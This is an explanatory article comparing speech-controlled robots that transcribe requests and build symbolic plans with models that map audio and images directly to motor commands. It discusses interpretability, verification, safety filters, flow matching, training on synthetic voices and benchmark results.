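# Robots that act directly on speech: what is lost when no symbolic plan is produced

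## Two routes from a spoken request to motor commands

Speech-controlled robots turn a spoken request into the movement of an arm, gripper or wheels. The input is a microphone signal, usually together with images from one or more cameras. The output is a stream of motor commands, the numbers that set where the robot's hand goes next or how hard a joint pushes. Engineers have two main ways of getting from input to output. Some systems transcribe the request, work out a list of steps from the words, and carry them out one at a time. Others use a single neural network to turn sound and images into motor commands, with nothing in between that a person could read.

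A motor command can be a hand pose, a set of joint states or a torque at each joint (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, 2024). The model in *VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) outputs seven numbers per step: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Many networks, including those in very direct systems, output only a hand pose, and conventional control software computes the joint angles.

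Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot, "Turn the stove off, then take the pan to the sink, and keep it away from the laptop." The goal is to have the stove off and the pan in the sink. The word "then" adds an ordering rule that the pan stays where it is until the stove is off. The last clause adds a distance rule that applies the whole time the pan is moving, but it doesn't specify the distance. A programmer, a planner or a network has to decide whether "away" means 20 centimetres or 50 before a machine can apply the rule.

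### Through a transcript and a plan

On the longer route, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software first turns the audio into text. A planner then turns the text into a symbolic plan, a sequence of named actions with stated objects, such as pick(pan). In a full symbolic plan, each action also has written preconditions, the facts that must hold before it starts, and written effects, the facts that it changes. The standard notation for these is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action name refers to a skill, a reusable piece of behaviour such as grasping an object or driving to the refrigerator. Programmers write some skills, and robots learn others from demonstrations. A system that produces a symbolic plan and then carries out each step with a skill or a motion planner is called a hybrid pipeline.

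*Instruct2Act* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that takes this route and runs offline. The recogniser Whisper transcribes the request. A small network trained on paired instructions and action lists then predicts an ordered sequence from a vocabulary of ten actions, including reach, grasp, lift, move and place. An object detector looks for the named object in the camera image. If the object is missing, the robot halts the task, and if the request left out the object or the destination, the system asks the user for it. After these checks, a trajectory model shapes the movement for each action, while a controller computes velocity commands from the gap between the gripper and its target. The network predicted actions with 91.5 percent accuracy, and the robot completed 90 percent of its trials across four kinds of task, such as picking and pouring.

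In that format, the kitchen request would come out roughly as follows:

```
turn_off(stove)
reach(pan)
grasp(pan)
lift(pan)
move(pan, sink)
place(pan, sink)
release(pan)
```

The ten-action vocabulary has no action for a stove knob, so someone would have to add one, along with a matching skill, before the robot could plan for this request. Once the list exists, a cook can quickly see that the stove comes first, but the list doesn't mention the laptop. The step move(pan, sink) specifies the destination but not the path, so the distance rule is lost at this stage unless it is stored elsewhere in the system. A program would also have little to check the list against, because the published action table describes each action in a line of English and gives no preconditions or effects.

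Other planners on this route use a large language model instead of a purpose-built network. In *LLM-Powered Interactive Robotic Action Synthesis from Multimodal Speech, Gestures, and Music* (2026), the prompt combines the transcript with a recognised hand gesture and the tempo of any music, and the model builds a sequence from primitive actions such as stand, sit, jump and rotate.

### Through one network

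The direct route grew out of the vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA starts as a pretrained vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and is trained further on recordings of robot movement to output motor commands. Zhao and colleagues contrast VLAs with earlier systems such as SayCan, in which the pretrained model only arranges ready-made skills. Most VLAs take typed instructions. The simplest way to make one respond to speech is to put a speech recogniser in front of it. This forms a cascade, in which the recogniser transcribes the request and the VLA acts on the text.

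A speech-to-action model maps raw audio and camera images to motor commands without producing a transcript or a plan. VLAS works this way, apart from a side module that recognises the speaker's voice and looks up stored text about that person. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, converted an existing VLA, π0.5, to speech input. The resulting model, Speech-π0.5, represents the spoken sentence as 32 vectors. Neither system would produce a list that puts the stove before the pan, so a correct order would show only in the robot's movements.

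Researchers accept this for practical reasons. A speech recogniser takes time, and its mistakes carry over into later steps. A transcript also leaves out who spoke and in what tone. Zhao and colleagues give the example "Please pick up my cup". If several people own cups, the written words alone don't show which cup the speaker means.

The same approach has uses other than spoken commands to a robot arm. *OmniVinci* (2025) includes a navigation agent that follows spoken directions about as well as a comparable model follows written ones. ListenVLA, described in *Listen Before Act* (2026), uses sound to help control a robot arm in tasks where camera images alone don't determine the right action.

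### The transcript and the plan are separate things

Moving from a hybrid pipeline to a speech-to-action model removes two written artefacts, the transcript of what the robot took the person to have said and the plan for what it will do in response. Because both disappear together, the effects of losing one are easily blamed on losing the other, but a designer can drop either and keep the other.

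A cascade with a vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps the transcript but produces no symbolic plan. For the kitchen request, an operator could confirm that the system transcribed "laptop" and not "desktop", but would not know in what order the robot would act or what path it would take.

The opposite case, a plan without a transcript, is rarer, and the clearest example uses household noises instead of speech. In *From Instruction to Event*, Ju, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a mobile robot that must respond to sounds such as a ringing phone or a beeping washing machine. A planner takes in the sound and one camera image and outputs a chain of skills, such as Navigate, Pick, Place. No step converts the sound into words. Several of the planners they tried are general models that also accept speech, so the same arrangement should work for spoken requests, though Ju and colleagues did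 not test this.

Their results also show that a written plan helps the people who build the robot, because it lets them score planning and execution separately. When the task was to pick up a noisy object and put it elsewhere, their best planner chose the right chain in 99.03 percent of episodes, and the robot completed 71.05 percent. When the task was to open or close something, such as a refrigerator door, the planner was right in 99.49 percent of episodes, but completion fell to 28.67 percent. Giving the robot the correct plan and the target's position raised completion only to 30.38 percent. The weakness was therefore in the skills, and improving the planner would have gained almost nothing. With a speech-to-action model, an evaluator gets only the completion rate and must judge from video whether the network misunderstood the request or carried it out badly.

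Some systems combine the two routes. In OmniAct, which Shi, Huai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy*, a planner turns transcribed speech into a structured list of skill calls, and a VLA carries out the physical ones. A lamp or heater returns a code for success or failure after a command. The VLA returns no such signal, so a second model inspects camera frames during the movement and stops the robot if the task seems to have gone wrong. In such a system, people can read which skills the plan calls, but a network generates the motor commands, as on the direct route.

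| | Symbolic plan | No symbolic plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript** | Instruct2Act (Sharma and colleagues); OmniAct (Shi and colleagues) | Whisper in front of π0.5, the comparison system of Nan and colleagues |
| **No transcript** | Sound-triggered planner (Ju and colleagues) | VLAS (Zhao and colleagues); Speech-π0.5 (Nan and colleagues) |

Labels in the literature can hide which route a system takes. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts planners by their input into text, vision, audio and multimodal. By its description, though, an audio-based system usually contains a recogniser that converts the command into text before planning begins, so most of these systems still produce a transcript.

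### From symbols to embeddings

Having a plan is also more a matter of degree than the table suggests. Cohen and colleagues place systems that connect language to robot behaviour on a spectrum, according to how they represent the meaning of a command. The spectrum runs from symbols defined by hand to embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a network has learned and that lead straight to low-level control. Formal logic is at the symbolic end, followed by PDDL, program code, sequences of predefined skills, sub-goals in the form of sentences or pictures, and then networks that output hand poses or joint states.

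Within the symbolic half, Cohen and colleagues draw a distinction that matters for the laptop. A goal-based representation describes how the world should be, and an action-based one describes what to do. "Avoid the red room" becomes "not red room" in logic. As a list of actions it might become north, north, west, west, north, north, which avoids the room in one particular building and contains no trace of the rule. The seven-line pan plan has the same defect. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, can state the whole kitchen request in one line:

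◇ in(pan, sink) ∧ ( ¬moved(pan) U off(stove) ) ∧ □ ¬near(pan, laptop)

The diamond means "at some point", U means "until", and the square means "always". The formula requires the pan to be in the sink at some point, to stay unmoved until the stove is off, and never to be near the laptop. It also requires the stove to be off at some point. The formula makes the distance rule explicit, but "near" still needs a numerical distance, and the robot still needs a camera system that finds the laptop reliably. Cohen and colleagues count the link between symbols and noisy, partial perception among the main difficulties of any formal safety method.

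They credit the symbolic end with precise meanings, a smaller learning problem that needs less data, and a basis for interpretability and formal guarantees. Software can check whether a model of the system meets a specification and return a counterexample if it doesn't. But the vocabulary is fixed, so the robot cannot represent a request that its symbols do not cover, as with the missing stove knob. Large language models have made it much easier to translate everyday language into formal notation, but someone still has to choose the symbols and connect them to the physical world.

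At the embedding end, a network can represent meanings for which nobody has defined a symbol, but it needs far more data and computing than a symbolic system does. Cohen and colleagues list long sequences of behaviour, explanations and safety guarantees among the open problems for this approach. They wrote in 2024 that existing deep learning methods had no "clear pathway" to the interpretability and safety that formal methods offer. They also observed that most systems combine the two approaches. SayCan, for example, has a fixed list of skills, and each skill is a neural network.

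### Verification, inspection and enforcement

A robot can do well on guarantees and badly on interpretability, or the reverse, although the two are often cited together as benefits of symbols.

Verification shows that a stated property holds for every case covered by a model of the system, while testing covers only a sample of cases. Nan and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes per condition, which gives a good estimate of how often their robot succeeds but cannot show that it never carries a pan over a laptop. Cohen and colleagues cite the industrial safety standard 61508, which they read as requiring proof of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. To support that figure at 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a robot would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

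Inspection lets a person see what the robot intends to do before it moves. A cook who reads a plan that begins with turn_off(stove) has inspected the plan but hasn't verified it. Reading it is still useful because the cook may notice that the robot has picked the wrong pan. A formal check would miss that mistake if the specification contained the same error.

A rule is enforced if it holds whatever the planner or network outputs. The usual tool is a safety filter, a program between the model and the motors that changes or blocks commands that would break a stated constraint. A filter that stops the arm 30 centimetres from the laptop works regardless of why the arm is moving there, so it can be used with a network that nobody can interpret. The filter does not ensure that the pan reaches the sink, and it can enforce the ordering rule only if a sensor reports whether the stove is off.

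Cohen and colleagues separate semantic safety, such as never entering the nursery, from kinematic safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying within joint limits. The laptop rule belongs partly to each, because it comes from the meaning of a sentence but whether the robot follows it depends on the exact path of the pan. A planner could therefore produce a step list that passes every check on the order of the stove and pan steps, and a person could approve it, but the skill that carries out move(pan, sink) could still swing the pan across the keyboard.

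## How a speech-to-action model works

VLAS and Speech-π0.5 first convert the sound of a request into vectors, which are lists of numbers in the format that a language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors together with vectors from the camera images, and its output becomes motor commands. VLAS picks each movement from a fixed set of values, while Speech-π0.5 produces continuous numbers.

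### From a sound wave to vectors

A microphone records the kitchen request as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 per second. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures each slice's energy in several frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wider at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It keeps much of the speaker's pitch, pace and emphasis along with the words. VLAS, by Zhao and colleagues, uses 80 frequency bands and pads every recording to 3,000 slices, enough for 30 seconds. If the kitchen request takes five seconds to say, it would fill about 500 of them.

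A speech encoder then converts the spectrogram into vectors that describe the sound around each moment. VLAS and Speech-π0.5 both use the encoder from Whisper, a recogniser that often transcribes speech for text-based robot models. They leave out Whisper's decoder, which writes the transcript one piece at a time. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training never changes its weights. It outputs 1,500 vectors per recording, one for every 20 milliseconds.

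A language model represents each token, usually a short piece of text, as a vector. Its layers combine the vectors through attention, a calculation in which each position draws on information from other positions. Long inputs require a lot of computation, so VLAS joins every five neighbouring speech vectors into one, which leaves 300. A small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then maps each of the 300 into the space of the word vectors. About 50 of them would represent the kitchen request, and the rest would represent padding.

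The camera images go through a similar process, with their own encoder and MLP. VLAS puts the speech vectors, any stored text about the speaker and the image vectors into a single sequence, which the language model processes together. For the robot to find the pan, attention has to connect the sound of the word "pan" with the part of the image that shows one. The model has to learn this connection in training because no programmer writes it.

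### Movement as a string of tokens

VLAS continues this row of vectors by predicting one token after another, as a language model continues a sentence, but these tokens represent movement. An action consists of seven numbers, and Zhao and colleagues divide each number's range into 256 equal bins. If a hand could move up to 5 centimetres either way along one axis in a step, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide. To represent the bins, the researchers reuse the 256 least common tokens in the language model's vocabulary.

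The model predicts the seven bins in order, and each prediction depends on the bins already chosen. If s is the speech, O the images and a₁ to a₇ the seven bins, the probability of a complete action is:

p(a | s, O) = p(a₁ | s, O) × p(a₂ | s, O, a₁) × … × p(a₇ | s, O, a₁, …, a₆)

There are 256⁷ possible actions, about 72 quadrillion, but the model makes only seven choices, each among 256 bins. A lookup then converts the bin numbers back into physical values for the robot's controller.

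This design turns robot control into ordinary next-token prediction, so developers can train the model with the same methods as a language model. However, it rounds the actions somewhat and needs at least seven predictions in sequence for every step of movement. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) argues that models of this type struggle with fast, dexterous work such as folding laundry. A newer encoding, FAST, reduces the problem by compressing a run of actions into fewer tokens.

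### Movement as a flow

Speech-π0.5 shortens the speech sequence much more than VLAS does. Nan and colleagues first map the 1,500 encoder vectors into the language model's space and then reduce them to 32. Each of the 32 is a weighted mixture of all 1,500. The network computes the weights by comparing the sound with a learned query vector. A single speech vector can therefore combine sound from the beginning and end of the request.

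The vision-language model inside π0.5 was trained on images and text, so it needs some adjustment to use speech. Nan and colleagues freeze its weights and add low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices whose output is added to that of the existing layers. If a layer multiplies its input h by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wh + BAh, where A shrinks the input to 16 numbers and B expands it again. For a layer 2,048 numbers wide, W has about 4.2 million weights and the adapter about 65,000.

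Each of the 18 layers has an audio adapter, which applies only at the positions of the speech vectors, and a task adapter, which applies at the positions of text and actions. Nan and colleagues separated them because a single adapter tended to overfit the training voices. On one set of ten simulated tasks, unfamiliar accents reduced the success rate from 69 to 38 percent with a single adapter, but only from 86.0 to 84.8 percent with separate adapters. On the other set, the single-adapter version lost less than one percentage point, so only the first set provides evidence of overfitting. The version with separate adapters had a clearly higher success rate on both sets.

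Speech-π0.5 produces motor output by flow matching, the method used in π0.5 and, before that, in π0. Flow matching addresses a difficulty in copying human demonstrations. Suppose half of the demonstrators carry the pan past the left side of the laptop and half past the right. A network that learned to output the average path would carry the pan straight over the keyboard. A model that outputs discrete tokens can avoid this by giving high probabilities to bins on the left and right and low probabilities to those in the middle. Flow matching does something similar with continuous numbers and, as *ACG* (2025) notes, can capture the variety in human demonstrations.

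The method fills an action chunk, a short run of future motor commands, with random numbers and then moves them in small steps towards a plausible movement. Black and colleagues used chunks of 50 commands in π0. To create a training example, a program takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

X(τ) = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. In between, it changes at the constant rate A − ε. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ, the images and the instruction, and it learns to predict this rate, or velocity, v. Training reduces the squared error:

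‖v(X(τ), τ, images, instruction) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their procedure for generating actions requires A − ε, the form used in *Listen Before Act*.

For example, if one number in the chunk has a recorded value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the target velocity is the difference, 1.2. A quarter of the way from the noise to the recorded value, the mixture is −0.1, and moving at 1.2 for the remaining 0.75 of the time gives 0.8.

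In use there is no recorded movement to aim for. The program draws fresh noise, asks the network for a velocity and takes a small step δ in that direction:

X(τ + δ) = X(τ) + δ × v(X(τ), τ, images, instruction)

π0 takes ten steps of 0.1. In the laptop example, the first predictions point somewhere between left and right, because the noise is compatible with both paths. As the numbers drift to one side, the predictions increasingly favour that side. The random starting numbers can therefore determine which way the pan goes, and an engineer who has seen it pass on the left once cannot conclude that it will do so again.

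A separate set of weights, the action expert, predicts the velocities. In π0 it has 300 million parameters, compared with 3 billion in the vision-language model. The larger model processes the images and instruction once, and the action expert reuses the results in all ten steps. Running the action expert ten times still adds delay. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's recent actions instead of from noise.

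### Training on synthetic voices

Robot datasets usually come with typed instructions, so both teams used text-to-speech software to produce spoken ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained VLAS in three stages. They first trained it to recognize speech using LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and updated only the MLP between the speech encoder and the language model. They then trained the language model as well, on more transcription and on typed and spoken questions about images. They made the spoken questions by converting 185,000 questions from an existing dataset into speech, using more than a thousand voices. In the last stage, the model learned to reproduce recorded robot actions from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They converted each of CALVIN's 389 instructions into speech in 500 voices, producing about 194,000 recordings, and replaced typed instructions with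 spoken ones in half of the training samples.

Before the robot training stage, VLAS could transcribe speech almost as well as Whisper, with a word error rate on LibriSpeech of 2.79 percent compared with Whisper's 2.7 percent. The design allows a network like this to write a transcript, but VLAS generates only action tokens when it controls a robot.

Nan and colleagues trained Speech-π0.5 in two stages. In the first, they used the original text-based model as a teacher, giving it a typed instruction and the new model a spoken version, then adjusting the speech components to reduce the difference between the outputs. This stage used 100,000 robot instructions in about 30 synthetic voices. In the second stage, they trained the adapters and the layers that convert speech into tokens on robot demonstrations, using the flow-matching error. They updated the audio adapter more slowly than the task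 adapter so that learning to move would not overwrite what it had learned about speech.

These training recipes limit what a model can learn from a voice. In the second stage of VLAS and the first of Speech-π0.5, the correct output is the same whoever speaks. The robot data pairs synthetic voices with movements recorded for typed instructions. Nothing in the data links an urgent tone to a faster movement or a hesitant one to a pause. The encoder may preserve the tone, but training does little to make the later layers use it. VLAS avoids this limit for speaker identity by using a separate voice-recognition module.

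Synthetic speech is also cleaner than speech in a kitchen. When Zhao and colleagues tested VLAS with recordings of ten people, performance dropped only slightly, from an average of 3.70 tasks in a row out of five with new synthetic voices to 3.61. Nan and colleagues used synthetic voices for both training and testing, so their results don't show how Speech-π0.5 would perform with real speakers.

### Time to the first movement

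In a cascade, the robot model cannot start until Whisper's decoder has finished the transcript. Nan and colleagues measured the delay on an H100, a graphics processor made for data centres. Transcription took 216.7 milliseconds and π0.5 then took another 107.7, so the first action came after 324.4 milliseconds. Speech-π0.5 took 109.1 milliseconds, about a third as long, but completed fewer tasks than the cascade.

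The direct model starts about 215 milliseconds sooner on each request. After the first action, a cascade can reuse its transcript for every new action chunk, so the direct model has no similar advantage while the arm is moving.

It is also unclear how much time the model spends processing speech. Speech-π0.5 took only 1.4 milliseconds longer than π0.5 with text, but Nan and colleagues also report that the speech stage was 94 to 97 percent shorter, which would leave between 6.5 and 13 of the original 216.7 milliseconds. They give no separate time for the encoder that might explain the difference. The time saved over using a separate recogniser would also depend on the hardware and the recogniser, since a robot's onboard computer is usually slower than an H100 and a smaller recogniser is faster than the large version of Whisper used in this test.

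### Earlier models and one that also talks

Robots could act on sound without a transcript before VLAs existed. In *Robot Sound Interpretation* (2019), Chang, Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid recognition errors that make no sense in context, such as "move to the feet" for "move to the fridge". Their network compressed a spoken word into 64 numbers, kept these for the whole task, and combined them with camera images to steer a wheeled robot or a robot arm towards one of four objects. It learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The spoken commands were single words such as "two" or "house", but the same network could learn to respond to musical notes or a car horn.

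The reward relied on measurements that a programmer had to choose for each task, such as the distance to the target. *Learning Visual-Audio Representations for Voice-Controlled Robots* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removed that work by training a network to place matching images and sounds close together on the surface of a sphere. The reward was the similarity between the current camera image and the command. This version also handled short spoken phrases such as "Switch the lights on" in simulated living rooms. On a real arm, about an hour of data collection and another hour of training gave a success rate of 89.6 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for a model trained only on varied simulations.

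*End-to-End Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ELLSA, a more recent model that can hold a conversation while it moves. For each one-second block, ELLSA takes in the sound and the current camera images, then outputs a few words or a silence token, followed by a second of movement encoded as FAST tokens. One set of weights, the speech expert, processes sound and text, and another, the action expert, processes images and movement. Each can use the other's results through attention. With spoken instructions, ELLSA completed 89.4 percent of tasks on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Nan and colleagues also used.

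Wang and colleagues trained ELLSA to refuse instructions it could not carry out. These included nonsensical requests, requests for an object or colour not in the scene, and requests for a movement the arm could not make. ELLSA refused all 160 faulty instructions in the test and gave a reason each time, such as that there was no apple. Wang and colleagues judged most of the reasons sensible but did not assess them formally. The test also did not include requests that are possible but dangerous, such as putting the laptop on a hot stove.

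ELLSA should also stop moving and reply "Action Cancelled" when someone interrupts it with a phrase such as "Hold on" or "Do not move". It did so in 94.3 percent of trials. However, the test recordings used the same ten phrases as the training recordings, and people in a hurry may well say something else. The spoken stop command is useful in conversation but too unreliable for an emergency stop.

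### What a person or program could read along the way

ELLSA's replies are readable, but they are not a plan. During a task, it can answer questions about the present scene. For example, it can reply that the bowl is in its gripper when asked "Where is the black bowl now?", and it answered 82.5 percent of such questions correctly. When nobody asks anything, its text output during a movement is only a series of silence tokens.

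VLAS and Speech-π0.5 provide even less text. Their intermediate results are as follows:

| Quantity | VLAS | Speech-π0.5 | What can be read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Waveform, then spectrogram | Waveform, then spectrogram | A person can replay the request; a separate recogniser can transcribe it |
| Encoder output | 1,500 vectors | 1,500 vectors | No words, unless someone runs Whisper's decoder on it |
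| Speech tokens | 300 vectors | 32 vectors | No labelled content |
| Image tokens | Vectors from two camera views | Vectors from camera images | No labelled objects |
| Internal activations | Vectors at every layer | Vectors at every layer | No labelled content |
| Unfinished action | Up to six of seven bins | Partly random action chunk | Incomplete or noisy numbers |
| Finished action | Seven numbers | Action chunk | Where the hand should go next |

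Because both models leave Whisper's encoder unchanged, an engineer could run Whisper's decoder, which the models omit, in parallel and get a transcript without delaying the robot's first movement. The transcript would show whether the encoder's output contained the word "laptop", but not whether the later layers had used that word, since they receive the encoder's vectors and not the text.

A model that carries out the kitchen request correctly must represent the stove somewhere in those layers, or the hand would not go there. But no single number stands for "stove", and no variable records that the stove comes before the pan or that the laptop needs a clear space around it. Researchers can train probes to look for such facts, which the network does not label.

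The only readable item in VLAS is the stored text about the speaker. This text may name an object, for example by stating that the blue cup belongs to Anna. But someone wrote it before the request, and it contains no information about what the robot will do.

The original π0.5 shows that the direct route leaves room for more. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, had the model write a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it generated actions. If o is the robot's observation, ℓ the request, ℓ̂ the subtask and a the action chunk, the calculation splits into two parts:

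π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

An operator could read "turn off the stove" and see what the robot was about to attempt. But the action part of the formula depends only on the subtask and the observation, not on the original request. If the next subtask were simply "take the pan to the sink", the network would generate the movement without the rule about the laptop. A later model in the same series, *π\*0.6* (2025), also predicts subtasks. Nan and colleagues describe no subtask prediction in Speech-π0.5.

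That leaves the finished action, which a program can read exactly. At 50 commands per second, the highest rate that Black and colleagues report for π0, a chunk of 50 covers one second of movement. Software given the arm's shape and the laptop's position could calculate whether the pan would come too close to the laptop during that second. It could not determine whether the robot will go to the sink afterwards, because the network has not yet generated that movement.

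## What is lost and kept when speech is not transcribed

Developers leave out the transcript mainly to avoid a speech recogniser's mistakes and to keep information that the written words omit. If a recogniser transcribes "take the pan to the sink" as "take the can to the sink", a robot that relies on the transcript looks for a can.

A better recogniser would correct misheard words, but a plain list of words would still leave out the alarm in a speaker's voice and the hiss of a pot boiling over. The evidence on recognition errors is mixed, and most of it depends on which recogniser the researchers used.

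### Two robot benchmarks that disagree

Zhao and colleagues tested VLAS on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 chains of five tasks. For comparison, they trained a text-only VLA from the same components. This model completed an average of 3.80 tasks per chain with correct typed instructions, but 3.13 when Whisper transcribed spoken instructions. VLAS, working directly from speech, averaged 3.70. The average for another VLA, RoboFlamingo, fell by a similar amount, from 4.09 with typed instructions to 3.41 with Whisper.

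The losses from transcription add up over a chain of tasks. Whisper lowered success on the first task from 95.5 to 88.7 percent, and on each later task by another 5 to 9 percentage points among the chains still running. The text model finished 40.2 percent of chains with Whisper and 58.2 percent with typed instructions, while VLAS finished 54.6 percent.

VLAS had an advantage, though, because it had trained on spoken versions of the benchmark's own instructions, while Whisper was used off the shelf. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to this difference. They did not train Whisper on the same recordings or match its transcripts to the nearest known instruction, and either step might have recovered much of the loss.

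The effect of recognition errors also varied between tests. In a scene missing from the models' training data, the text model completed 2.14 tasks on average with typed instructions and 2.04 with Whisper transcripts, while VLAS completed 2.40. With Whisper transcripts, the text model completed fewer first tasks but slightly more full chains than with correct text. Recognition errors can't explain the increase in full chains, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

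Nan and colleagues report that the cascade outperformed Speech-π0.5 on LIBERO. It succeeded 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.2 percent for Speech-π0.5, on tasks that vary the arrangement of objects, and 95.0 percent compared with 86.0 percent on tasks that vary the objects themselves. Speech-π0.5 therefore failed more than twice as often on both. With 500 episodes per condition, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

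The cascade in this test may not have used a real transcript. The caption describes it as Whisper plus a π0.5 "text oracle", and "oracle" usually means that a model received the correct answer, here the correct text. Nan and colleagues don't explain the term or report a word error rate. If the model did receive correct text, 95.6 percent is the most to expect from a real cascade, because recognition errors would lower the score.

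A direct model loses some performance by working from sound. VLAS completed only 0.10 fewer tasks per chain than the text model did with correct instructions, while Speech-π0.5 scored 6 to 9 percentage points below the cascade. A direct model performs better when a recogniser's mistakes would reduce performance by more than this loss.

### How good the recogniser has to be

The clearest test of this trade-off uses aerial photographs rather than robots. In *From Sound to Sense*, Pang (2026) studied models that take a spoken description, such as "the chimney in the left", and draw a box around the object. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Speech and text enter the same decoder, so differences between vision systems don't affect the comparison.

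Pang trained two recognisers on 80,973 synthetic recordings of such descriptions. The weaker one had a small speech module and about an hour and a half of training, while the stronger one had a larger module and about 11 hours. On the same 500 descriptions, the cascade with the weaker recogniser placed 53.0 percent of boxes correctly, compared with 61.2 percent for a basic direct model and 72.0 percent for the best direct model. But the cascade with the stronger recogniser reached 80.8 percent, almost the same as the 81.0 percent the system achieved with correct text.

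The weaker recogniser often got words for spatial relations wrong, and those words distinguish one vehicle from another. It once turned "the vehicle at the bottom" into "the vehicle on the vehicle". A similar mistake in the kitchen request could keep "laptop" but lose "away from".

| Test | Direct speech | Recogniser plus text model | Correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, tasks completed out of five (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.70 | 3.13 | 3.80 |
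| CALVIN, unfamiliar scene (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| LIBERO, varied arrangement (Nan and colleagues) | 89.2% | 95.6%, possibly with correct text | Not listed separately |
| LIBERO, varied objects (Nan and colleagues) | 86.0% | 95.0%, possibly with correct text | Not listed separately |
| Aerial images, weaker recogniser and basic direct model (Pang) | 61.2% | 53.0% | 81.0% |
| Aerial images, stronger recogniser and best direct model (Pang) | 72.0% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

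CALVIN resembles the case with the weaker recogniser, and LIBERO resembles the case with the stronger one. This difference in recogniser quality is the most likely explanation for the disagreement, but nobody can confirm it from the papers because neither robot team published its recogniser's error rate on its own commands.

The stronger recogniser was also tested on easy speech. Synthetic voices used a limited vocabulary in sentences much like those in its training data, whereas people at home phrase requests in many more ways. Pang argues that using speech directly remains the only option where no suitable recordings exist for training a recogniser. That should be rare in robotics, because the synthetic recordings on which both robot teams trained their models could also train a recogniser.

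### When the words are enough

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers a way to decide in advance whether a transcript will do. The models in this study answer in text and don't control robots. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(T; Y) does the same for the transcript. The difference is what the sound adds:

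ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A correct transcript of "take the pan to the sink" already gives the destination, so ΔI is close to zero. ΔI could be large for "pick up my cup" in a shared kitchen, because the voice may be the only clue to whose cup it is.

Billa predicted that where ΔI is near zero, a speech model and a cascade built on the same language model would give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. One speech model, Ultravox, came close. When it sorted news stories by topic, its agreement with the matching cascade was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, agreed less with its cascade, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 across three tasks.

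The cascades handled background noise better than the speech models. With other voices as loud as the speaker, the best cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. This matters for a robot in a kitchen where several people talk at once, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Nan and colleagues report tests with background noise.

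In Billa's tests on television dialogue, most direct models had no clear advantage over the best cascade in recognizing emotion or sarcasm, although tone of voice should be their strength. The cascade named the speaker's emotion correctly in 51.8 percent of clips, and three open speech models did so in between 30.2 and 43.6 percent. On sarcasm, the cascade scored 60.0 percent and the open models between 52.8 and 61.0 percent. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 68.1 percent, was clearly better on sarcasm, and it only matched the cascade on emotion.

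Billa could still recover pitch and loudness from the open models' last layers, but deleting these signals from Ultravox lowered its scores on the two tasks by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Billa concludes that the training objective is the bottleneck. As described earlier, training on the robot models' data does not reward them for using tone either.

Those speech models are now fairly old. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 newer model configurations on 1,000 generated videos of people talking to an assistant or to each other during a video call. Of the 30, 21 improved when given a timestamped transcript instead of the sound. The weakest models improved, which suggests they had trouble making out the words. Models in the middle of the ranking got worse, probably because they had been using tone, speaker identity or background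 sound. The strongest kept their scores or improved.

A robot also has to decide whether a request is meant for it, which the same benchmark tests with pairs of videos. In one video someone addresses the assistant, and in the other people talk only to each other. The five best configurations treated both videos alike in 71.1 percent of these pairs, usually by replying to both. A robot with this weakness might take the pan away because one cook had asked another to do it.

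### Who is speaking

Speaker identity is the best-tested case of information that a plain transcript loses. Zhao and colleagues built simulated tasks that depend on who owns an object or what the speaker prefers. VLAS completed 86.5 percent of them with its voice lookup and 16.0 percent without it. A text model with no information about the speaker completed 19.2 percent.

The facts about ownership are in the stored text, and no network could work out from a voice alone that the blue cup belongs to Anna, so this drop doesn't show that the network can't use information in a voice. A more useful comparison gives the text model the same stored facts. With them, it completed 82.0 percent of the tasks, close to VLAS's result.

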